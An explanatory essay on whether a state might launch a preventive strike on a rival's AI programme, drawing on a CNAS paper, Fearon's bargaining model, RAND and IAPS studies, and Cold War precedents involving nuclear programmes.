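# Preventive Strikes on a Rival's AI Programme and the Problem of Retaliation

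## What a preventive strike on an AI programme means

A preventive strike on an AI programme is an attack by one state on the laboratories, data centres or power supplies that another state uses to develop AI, meant to keep that state from becoming more dangerous later. So far the idea exists in policy papers and planning exercises. Strategists who write about it mostly have the United States and China in mind. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the subject is as much about nuclear strategy as about AI.

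Suppose intelligence agencies tell an American president that a Chinese laboratory is about six months from an AI system able to do the work of top weapons designers, hackers and military planners, and that American laboratories are a year away. China is not massing forces or threatening anyone. The president could speed up the American programme, bargain with Beijing, or wait, since intelligence of this kind is often wrong. She could also order an attack on the data centres where the system is being trained, hoping to delay it long enough to matter. A Chinese leader could face the same choice if American laboratories were ahead.

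The attack in this story would be preventive, because the danger lies in what China might do with a power it does not yet have. In a pre-emptive strike, a government believes that an attack is hours or days away, perhaps because it sees crews fuelling the rival's missiles, and shoots first. People use the two words loosely, but the decisions are different. A government that pre-empts thinks war is coming whatever it does, while one that strikes preventively accepts a war, or the risk of one, that it could have put off, and does so based on a forecast. A strike on an AI system still in training is clearly preventive, but the distinction could be less clear if the rival had already built the system and seemed about to use it against other countries' networks.

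### What the attacker fears

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes warns that AGI's emergence might be neither a distinct event nor an observable one. Foreign sensors can detect the tremors from a nuclear test, but a finished training run produces no such signal. A government planning to strike "before AGI" may therefore not know how much time it has, or whether it is already too late.

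Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Strategists sometimes define it more narrowly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. A July 2025 CNAS report described the current path to breakthrough AI as amassing specialised chips in massive data centres. This dependence gives an attacker a physical target, because a large data centre is a building with a heavy power supply, while researchers carry their knowledge in their heads and can copy files.

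A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that this idea spread in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the ideas that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Together, the three ideas make a rival's progress look like an emergency. If AGI brought only a better economy and somewhat better weapons, few people would consider a preventive strike to stop a rival from building it.

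There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage would be decisive. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI might attack networks better than today's hackers do, but that this falls far short of leaving an enemy defenceless, partly because AGI would have no reliable way into systems kept physically disconnected from outside networks. A government can still act on the belief that the advantage would be decisive, even if that belief is wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a security risk in itself. They propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter a rival's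 AI-enabled forces, an approach they call "AGI Rideout".

### Sabotage, cyberattack and bombing

"Stopping the rival by force" covers several different acts. Sabotage in the narrow sense is covert damage by someone with physical access to the machines or their supplies. A cyberattack reaches the machines through software and networks, usually from abroad. Bombing, which military writers class as "kinetic" attack, destroys buildings and equipment with missiles or aircraft. The terms overlap a little, since Stokes counts cyber operations as a means of sabotage.

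For the government ordering the strike, the main difference between methods is how the victim will interpret the attack. The victim's engineers may mistake a sabotaged training run for their own error. A state can deny a cyberattack, and the victim can choose to believe the denial if it wants to avoid escalating. Nobody can explain away a missile strike, which would probably also kill people on the rival's soil.

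In March 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that the attack knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline. But Iran was already at war with the United States and was disrupting services in use, whereas a preventive strike would open hostilities in peacetime to hold back a rival's research.

### Stopping the programme and surviving the response

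Against a country without nuclear weapons, an attacker would mainly have to consider whether the strike would work and what conventional retaliation would follow. A nuclear-armed country can respond by destroying the attacker's cities. The attacker would therefore have to both stop the programme and survive the retaliation, and achieving one would not ensure the other.

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is the opening nuclear attack. In its most ambitious form, the attacker tries to destroy so much of the other side's arsenal that no serious reply is possible. The reply is called a second strike, and a state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. States protect that capability by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks.

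An attacker can try to prevent retaliation by striking the rival's nuclear weapons or the people who command them. A counterforce strike targets missiles, submarines and bombers, and it has to succeed almost completely. If a rival had 400 deliverable warheads and the attacker destroyed 95 per cent of them, 20 would remain, and each could wreck a city. A decapitation strike targets leaders and command posts, in the hope that the forces holding any surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Its chance of success depends on the rival's nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state decides on nuclear use and carries it out. A state that fears decapitation can arrange in advance for its forces to retaliate without its leaders.

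Bombing a rival's data centres leaves its nuclear arsenal intact. The attacker could keep the raid small and non-nuclear and trust that the rival would rather lose some computers than start a nuclear war. This may well be right, but the attacker struck because it thought the AI would decide the balance of power. If the rival thinks so too, it has lost something it values very highly and may be more willing to retaliate. The attacker could instead strike the rival's weapons and leadership at the same time, but that would turn an operation to delay a computing project into an all-out war, and a rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to fire first.

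### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

Writers on AI strategy had discussed such attacks before 2026, notably in the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, brought the subject wider attention. Stokes, who wrote the paper, was a national security official in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program. The paper presents his own views, since CNAS takes no institutional positions (CNAS, 2025).

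Stokes stipulates, rather than predicts, a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. He asks how the United States and China would behave when both are pursuing it, when one is close to it, when one has it, and when both have it. Some journalists missed that this was a stipulation, including Wilkins (2026), who wrote in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes assumes AGI to be inevitable. Stokes is also fairly cautious about China's intentions. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley, and he thinks it might never become one.

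Stokes ends with nine recommendations, which do not include bombing. He does recommend that the United States conduct a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. RAND already runs exercises of this type. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an acute crisis involving advanced AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means and how to prepare. Stokes's other recommendations include diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

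The passages that made headlines come from his discussion of what a "laggard state" could do about a rival in the lead. It could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by physical infiltration or by cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, his reason is that states already accept them to some degree as normal practice below the level of war. He lists kinetic attack last and calls it the "most dangerous" option, with the highest risk of escalation. He writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but that this would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

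Accounts differed on whether sabotage was an option or a recommendation. Wilkins wrote that the laggard "could" try it, while TechRadar wrote that the United States "should". TechRadar's headline went further and presented Stokes as telling Washington to bomb. A software-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presented the options as a proposal and then as a "recommendation".

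Stokes recommends that the US government prepare to decide whether to act against China's AI programme. He wants it to study the feasibility of cyber and kinetic measures, including strikes made before China has AGI. At an online event a week after the paper's publication, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

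Stokes discusses retaliation in less detail. He wants planners to weigh the risk of general war, but Dir.bg observed that he does not work through how China would probably respond to the bombing of its data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers and called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres over how someone might use them in future.

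Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, responded by describing talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". On the danger of war, it said only that both countries are nuclear powers and that what it means to advocate such strikes "needs no elaboration". It also warned that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The newspaper noted that Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, co-founded CNAS, and suggested that the think tank's ideas could become official policy.

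Global Times wrote of a "preemptive strike", although an attack made before China has AGI would be preventive. The difference matters a little because "pre-emptive" implies that China was about to attack. The article shows that Chinese commentators immediately connected data centres with nuclear war, although nobody had proposed a strike on China's nuclear arsenal. It is a newspaper article, however, and not a statement of nuclear policy.

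### How close the two programmes are

American models lead Chinese ones by roughly three to nine months on public measures from the second half of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the research group Epoch AI put another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

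It is unclear whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is closing. During the summer, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware later reported that it might be widening to nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories had made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. Those measures slow a rival's programme without a military strike.

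A country's AI models can lag further in the skills that worry military commanders than in general ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British-American test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2. That result is already dated, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has replaced the model tested. All these figures also leave out anything that either country's laboratories have built but not released, which is what an intelligence agency would most want to know about.

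The United States is ahead, so China is currently the "laggard state". TechRadar asked whether Beijing would then be justified in bombing American data centres out of self-preservation, and anyone who accepts the case for an American strike needs to answer that question. Washington would be in the laggard's place only if China made something like the "surprise technological breakthrough" that Stokes has in mind, and American intelligence would have to notice it in time.

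## Why a shift in power can make attack seem rational

A state that has fallen behind could bargain with the leader instead of attacking it. If American intelligence detected a Chinese breakthrough, Washington could demand limits on how China used the new system, and China would have good reason to agree, since it might otherwise lose its data centres and perhaps much more. Both countries would suffer in a war, so both should prefer a deal. Anyone who thinks a preventive strike could be rational has to explain why the two countries would fail to reach a deal.

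### The bargain that should prevent war

The political scientist James Fearon asked this question about wars in general in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagines two people dividing $100, either of whom can refuse to bargain and fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each person $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth $30 on average to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The same is true if one side is stronger. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect $60 from a fight and would settle for $61. The weaker person would expect nothing from a fight, so should be glad to accept the remaining $39.

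Fearon argues that the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining state fights now because it will be weaker later, ignores a possible bargain. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it could offer concessions now and in future to avoid an attack.

He finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate. This clearly applies to AI, since foreign governments cannot see most of what happens inside a laboratory. The second is a commitment problem, which arises when a deal would suit both sides but one would later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority could enforce it.

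Commitment problems can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. Fearon's example is the summer of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, which would have tempted Russia to pursue one. Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims that this logic made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it produced the First World War by itself.

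In this argument, the declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. A Chinese government could believe that the United States would never invade China and still worry that an America with superintelligence would dictate terms on Taiwan, trade and everything else.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger. In each case, the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power.

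### How large a shift is enough

A simple version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift has to be before attack seems rational. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 per year to whoever controls all of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and the winner would keep the whole stake for ever. War costs the declining state c per year from then on. Fearon counts this cost once, at the start, but spreading it out simplifies the arithmetic without changing the result. The discount factor d measures how much a government cares about the future, so with d = 0.9 a gain next year is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now. Next year, the declining state's chance of winning will fall by S to p − S and stay there.

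An attack now is worth p − c per year, which adds up to (p − c)/(1 − d). If the declining state waits, the most its rival can do for it this year is to hand over the entire stake, worth 1. From next year the rival sets the terms, and it will offer only just enough to make war not worth fighting, which is p − S − c per year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p − S − c)/(1 − d). Comparing the two values, attack pays when

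dS > (1 − d)(1 − p + c)

This is Fearon's condition in different symbols. With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.07, so attacking is worth more than waiting if S is above about 0.078. For example, if the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 42 per cent (S = 0.08), attacking is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2.98, even if the rival gives up everything for a year.

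Such a small shift could justify a war because the harm a war would do lowers the value of waiting almost as much as the value of attacking. If the declining state waits, a rival that knows how much it dreads a war will use that dread to demand more from it every year.

A high enough cost, however, rules out an attack. The rival cannot take more than the whole stake, so waiting is always worth at least the 1 that the declining state gets this year. With the same values of d and p, an attack is worth at most 1 once c reaches 0.4, so no shift in power is large enough to justify it. A c of 0.4 equals a single loss worth four years of the whole stake.

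The risk of nuclear retaliation easily pushes the expected loss from an attack above this limit. In this example, controlling the stake for ever is worth 10. Suppose leaders believe that nuclear retaliation would mean a loss ten times as large, or 100. A 4 per cent chance of retaliation then adds an expected loss of 4, which is enough on its own to make the attack irrational. An attacker would find it hard to get the risk much lower, because a state can arrange for its forces to retaliate even if its leaders are dead.

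But this limit holds only if losing the stake is the worst that can happen. If a government thinks its rival would later overthrow it, the later terms could be much worse than losing the dispute, and waiting could have negative value. If there is no limit to how bad those terms can get, c has to reach 4 to rule out every possible shift as a reason to attack (S cannot exceed p, since a chance of winning cannot fall below zero). The declining state might then accept a war ten times as costly. So in this model, a preventive strike on a nuclear power is hard to justify unless leaders think the rival's AI would threaten their state's survival or their own hold on power.

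The result also depends on the rival dictating the later terms. If war would do both sides equal damage and they split the gains from avoiding it evenly, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall by about 28 percentage points, instead of eight, before it would do better by attacking.

The speed of the shift also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 50 to 20 per cent in one year, attacking is worth 3 and waiting only 1. If the same drop takes ten years, at three points a year, the rival can offset each year's decline by giving the declining state a larger share of the stake in the meantime, so the declining state has no reason to attack.

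Fearon's model leaves out some things that would weaken the case for bombing an AI programme. In the model, victory settles the dispute permanently, whereas destroying data centres would only delay the rival. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor, so it doesn't account for a leader who gains from a war while other people suffer the harm.

Powell describes a second cause of war, which does not require a shift in power. A state may expect to lose more by deterring its rival for ever than by trying to eliminate the threat. A government tired of paying for an endless AI race might reason this way, but its attack would still have to end the threat permanently.

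### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war over AGI, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND later published a version with the same conclusion, titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

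They think the risk depends on four variables, which Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes from the RAND version. The first is the kind of power shift that leaders expect, which corresponds to S in the model. The second and third are how well the available preventive actions would work and what they would cost, which correspond roughly to p and c. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They count excessive demands that the rival would make once it was stronger as conflict, so this variable covers the later terms in Fearon's model.

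In their view, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. The risk falls if AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because other countries have time to catch up. They also recommend making attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no programme depends on a few vulnerable sites.

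Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more dangerous moment would then come after one country has AGI and sees a second about to get it. Fearon's model suggests a reason. A country with a monopoly would probably have a better chance of winning a war and suffer less in it. If it has an 80 per cent chance of victory and war costs it 0.1 per year, a fall of little more than three percentage points in that chance is enough to make attack pay. A laggard may be more frightened, but with a 30 per cent chance and a cost of 0.3 it expects to gain nothing from a war, so it should not attack whatever shift it expects, unless it fears something worse than losing the stake.

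Stokes's CNAS paper discusses sabotage and bombing by a laggard against the leader, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely case. If they are right, the United States would be more likely to attack China to keep a monopoly than China would be to attack the United States to prevent one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, it accepts two of their assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper argues that if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to attack it. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not grasp what was at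 stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if those adversaries thought they could win the race. The first contradicts the argument for racing, the second is probably impossible at the scale required, and the third means that America might lose.

They realise that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for the attacker as the superintelligence it feared. But they think an adversary might judge that it could keep an attack limited, whether it used cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Having non-nuclear options could therefore make an attack more likely. The adversary would have to attack before the system was finished, because once the United States had a decisive advantage, the adversary could no longer deter it.

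Oscar Delaney's IAPS analysis of superintelligence and deterrence starts from a similar premise, that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that writers disagree widely about the probability of preventive conflict. They place Burdette and Demelash's work at the low end and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high end.

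Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Katzke and Futerman describe what would follow from certain assumptions, not how likely war is, and Burdette and Demelash agree with a good deal of it. In the RAND version, they accept that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without a general war. But leaders would have to believe all of these things at once, which is a good reason to think the overall probability of war is low. The remaining dispute is over how plausible each belief is.

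### Whether the advantage would be large, fast and lasting

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift military power very much between nuclear states. In a chapter written thirty years after his article on war, for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points to North Korea. Its economy is tiny and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet the United States still cannot safely invade it and has failed to coerce it into giving up its weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

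If Fearon is right, a country could use AGI to double or triple its economy and still be unable to dictate terms to a rival with a secure arsenal. The shift in bargaining power would therefore be small. The main way his argument could fail is if AGI made the arsenal vulnerable, which he thinks is unlikely.

He concedes that AGI could help a country take or defend less vital territory, for example by improving its targeting. Such a shift is a weaker motive for a preventive strike. In Fearon's 1995 model, each state measures the cost of war against the value of the stake, so the cost of a nuclear war more easily rules out an attack when the stake is smaller.

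Power may also shift more slowly than the technology advances. An AGI might design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, make thousands of small decisions about production and train armed forces to use the drones. Fearon expects there will almost always be a delay between an idea and a working military capability. Clark points out that the delay could shrink if AI systems started to improve themselves and became able to change the military balance very quickly. The rising state would then have less time to make concessions before it became dominant.

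It matters just as much whether the rival's advantage would last. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning drops sharply next year but recovers fully two years later. The state could give up the entire stake during those two years and still do better than if it attacked. In the first numerical example, waiting would be worth at least 3.2, against 3 for an attack, however far its chance of winning fell. If the advantage lasted three years, waiting might be worth slightly less than attacking. These comparisons hold only if the rival does not use its lead to conquer or disarm the other state, and people who worry about a decisive strategic advantage expect that it would.

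Copying has helped keep the gap between Chinese and American models small, which makes a permanent monopoly look less likely, but the gap could widen. Patell and Guest mention that gains might compound, with a slightly better AI helping its developers build a much better one. Katzke and Futerman think that other states could keep up if progress were gradual, and that only an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap would give one state a decisive advantage.

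### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a government might attack because it feared its rival would soon be able to carry out a disarming first strike, even if AGI could never make one possible. Perry World House doubts that the advantage from AGI would be decisive, and concludes that preventive conflict should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share its doubts.

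Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends mainly on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. Persuading a president that superintelligence is close and would be decisive may make her take its dangers seriously, but it may also give her a reason to attack a rival. If Stokes is right that AGI is not yet Beijing's guiding aim, the risk is lower for now, but Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly after an impressive demonstration of AI.

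Better information would not necessarily prevent war. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when rivals could easily misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Such a race would help prevent wars that start from private information, but it would not solve a commitment problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. The British had been unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, and the more they learned, the surer they became that they could not accommodate him. A clear view into American laboratories might reassure China, or it might confirm that China had only a few months left to act.

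### Promising restraint

If the problem is that the leading state cannot commit itself to restraint, it might be able to find a way to do so. Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of IAPS, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. Their argument requires only that China or Russia might fear this, not that America will ever be able to do it. They think restraint is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won.

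Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once it had become overwhelmingly rich and powerful. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or may want different things once dominance is within reach.

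The simplest method is a public promise. A government that breaks its word may lose its allies' trust and its voters' support, so the promise constrains it to some degree. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. The loss of reputation would still matter, because ruling the world as a tyrant is less pleasant than leading it as an admired country. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make the state keep its promise.

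Spending money or accepting burdens would not show that the United States was sincere. In many disputes such sacrifices are informative because only a sincere state would make them. Here, a government planning to dominate everyone would gain even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one would, so it would gladly make the same sacrifices and wait. Spreading them over several years does not help, because the government would owe them whether or not it kept its promise.

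A deposit that America would forfeit by breaking its promise has a better chance of working. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America attacked a rival. It is hard to decide how many chips would be enough. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent in a year. To prevent an attack, the rising state would have to leave the declining state about 22 per cent of the stake every year. Breaking that promise would gain the rising state about 2.2 years' worth of the whole stake, so the deposit would have to be worth more than that. If AI made the stake grow, the deposit would have to grow too. A dominant America might also take its chips back by force.

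A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible. American developers could build AI systems that lacked the necessary capabilities, or that refused to use them even when ordered to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. China would also need to verify that the systems it knew about had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems without them, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the country. Even a harmless system could help scientists invent something that America could use as a weapon, or help engineers build a successor without the limits.

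Patell and Guest's more practical suggestions include regular diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force, though a law to do this would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. That definition could exclude an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

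They also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first. They say such mechanisms are far outside normal national security policy and that it is not obvious America should accept them. It seems very unlikely that any president would agree to the automatic destruction of American assets, especially one who believed the country was about to become dominant.

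The rising state could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers used to allow each other "compensation" when one of them gained territory, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. The equivalent today might be for the leading country to share its AI technology. That would reduce the shift in power, so the other side would depend less on promises, but the leader would have to give away much of what it had raced to obtain. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM's threats to attack.

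Promises are more useful when the adversary is uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to destroy China. It may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise would have to last only until then. Suppose the rising state in the earlier example promises to leave its rival half of the stake. If the declining state would lose only the stake were the promise broken, it should wait as long as it thinks the promise has at least a 45 per cent chance of holding. If a broken promise could also end its regime, it would need to be much more confident.

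## Past decisions to attack or spare a rival's nuclear programme

No state is known to have attacked another's AI laboratories to hold back their research, so the closest historical evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Governments have often had to decide, with poor information, how to respond to a rival nearing a weapon that they thought would change the balance of power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the 2025 strikes on Iran, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. It also lists cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it.

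### The United States and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in American planning after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended the ideal of never striking first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to be most tempted to attack when it has a monopoly to preserve, yet the United States did not attack to keep its own. This is a fairly weak counterexample, since the United States had few bombs for most of those years and overestimated how much time it had.

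In 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* compared four courses of action for the United States, including going to war with the Soviet Union in the near future. It forecast that, without a rapid military build-up, the country might face a disastrous situation by 1954, when the Soviet Union could have many more atomic bombs and perhaps hydrogen bombs. In Fearon's model, this kind of expected decline makes an early attack worthwhile.

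The document still rejected preventive war, mainly because it would not have worked. The only large offensive the United States could mount was an atomic one, which was not expected to make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would wreck the countries America wanted to protect. The document also predicted that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, and that many people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. It made an exception only for a pre-emptive blow against an attack already on its way or about to be delivered.

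### The United States and the Chinese bomb

The Kennedy administration went further towards attacking China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. According to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. Some officials worried less about China using a bomb than about its neighbours deciding that communism was winning and loosening their ties with Washington. Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple.

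In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. American officials then considered acting without him. They discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required a very large number of flights, which is probably why the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

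American intelligence was wrong about both the material China would use in its first bomb and when China would test it. Analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and they watched a site at Baotou where they thought a reactor was making it. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou, and had its first satisfactory material by January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running. In late August 1964 CIA analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, and the Americans did not learn that it contained uranium until they analysed the radioactive debris.

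Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did much to weaken the case for an attack. In a 1963 study, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. American forces could strike China, which could not strike the United States, and he expected Chinese leaders to use their bomb to deter attacks on their own territory. In a second study, in April 1964, he wrote that destroying the facilities would remove an immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build a bomb. But intelligence might have missed some targets, and an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

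On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The planner's studies were not the only reason. Johnson was also running for re-election on a peace platform and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Ten days later, Soviet diplomats turned down another American approach.

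Robert Johnson's forecast held up fairly well. On the day of the test China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and most governments reacted calmly. But his argument against attacking depended heavily on his view that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. Someone who believes that AI would give a rival control over everyone else would not accept that they could live with it, and might think even a four-year delay worth a serious risk.

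### Soviet threats against China in 1969

In August 1969, six years after Khrushchev rebuffed a similar approach from Kennedy's envoy, a Soviet diplomat asked a State Department analyst over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Sino-Soviet crisis had begun that March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed river island (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*). Moscow wanted border talks and tried to frighten China into them by broadcasting nuclear threats in Mandarin on Soviet radio and having bomber crews practise strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities.

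The State Department put the chance of a Soviet strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Its analysts thought that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China might rebuild, and that an attack could start a long and possibly all-out war. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, took the danger more seriously because he doubted that the Soviets would ask such questions lightly. It remains unclear whether Moscow ever intended to attack.

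China had ignored the broadcasts in the spring. It became much more worried after the director of the CIA told reporters on 27 August that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about a strike. Within weeks Beijing agreed to talks, which Gerson considers a rare case of nuclear threats compelling another country to act. But Chinese leaders then began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so. The threat brought China to negotiations, but it also raised the risk of an accidental nuclear war, which Moscow almost certainly did not want.

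China had been a nuclear power for only five years and did not trust its arsenal to deter the Soviet Union. According to Gerson, it relied mainly on its huge army and the prospect of a long conventional war. It is therefore hard to know how much China's nuclear weapons did to prevent a Soviet strike, if one was ever close.

### Osirak and what Iraq did next

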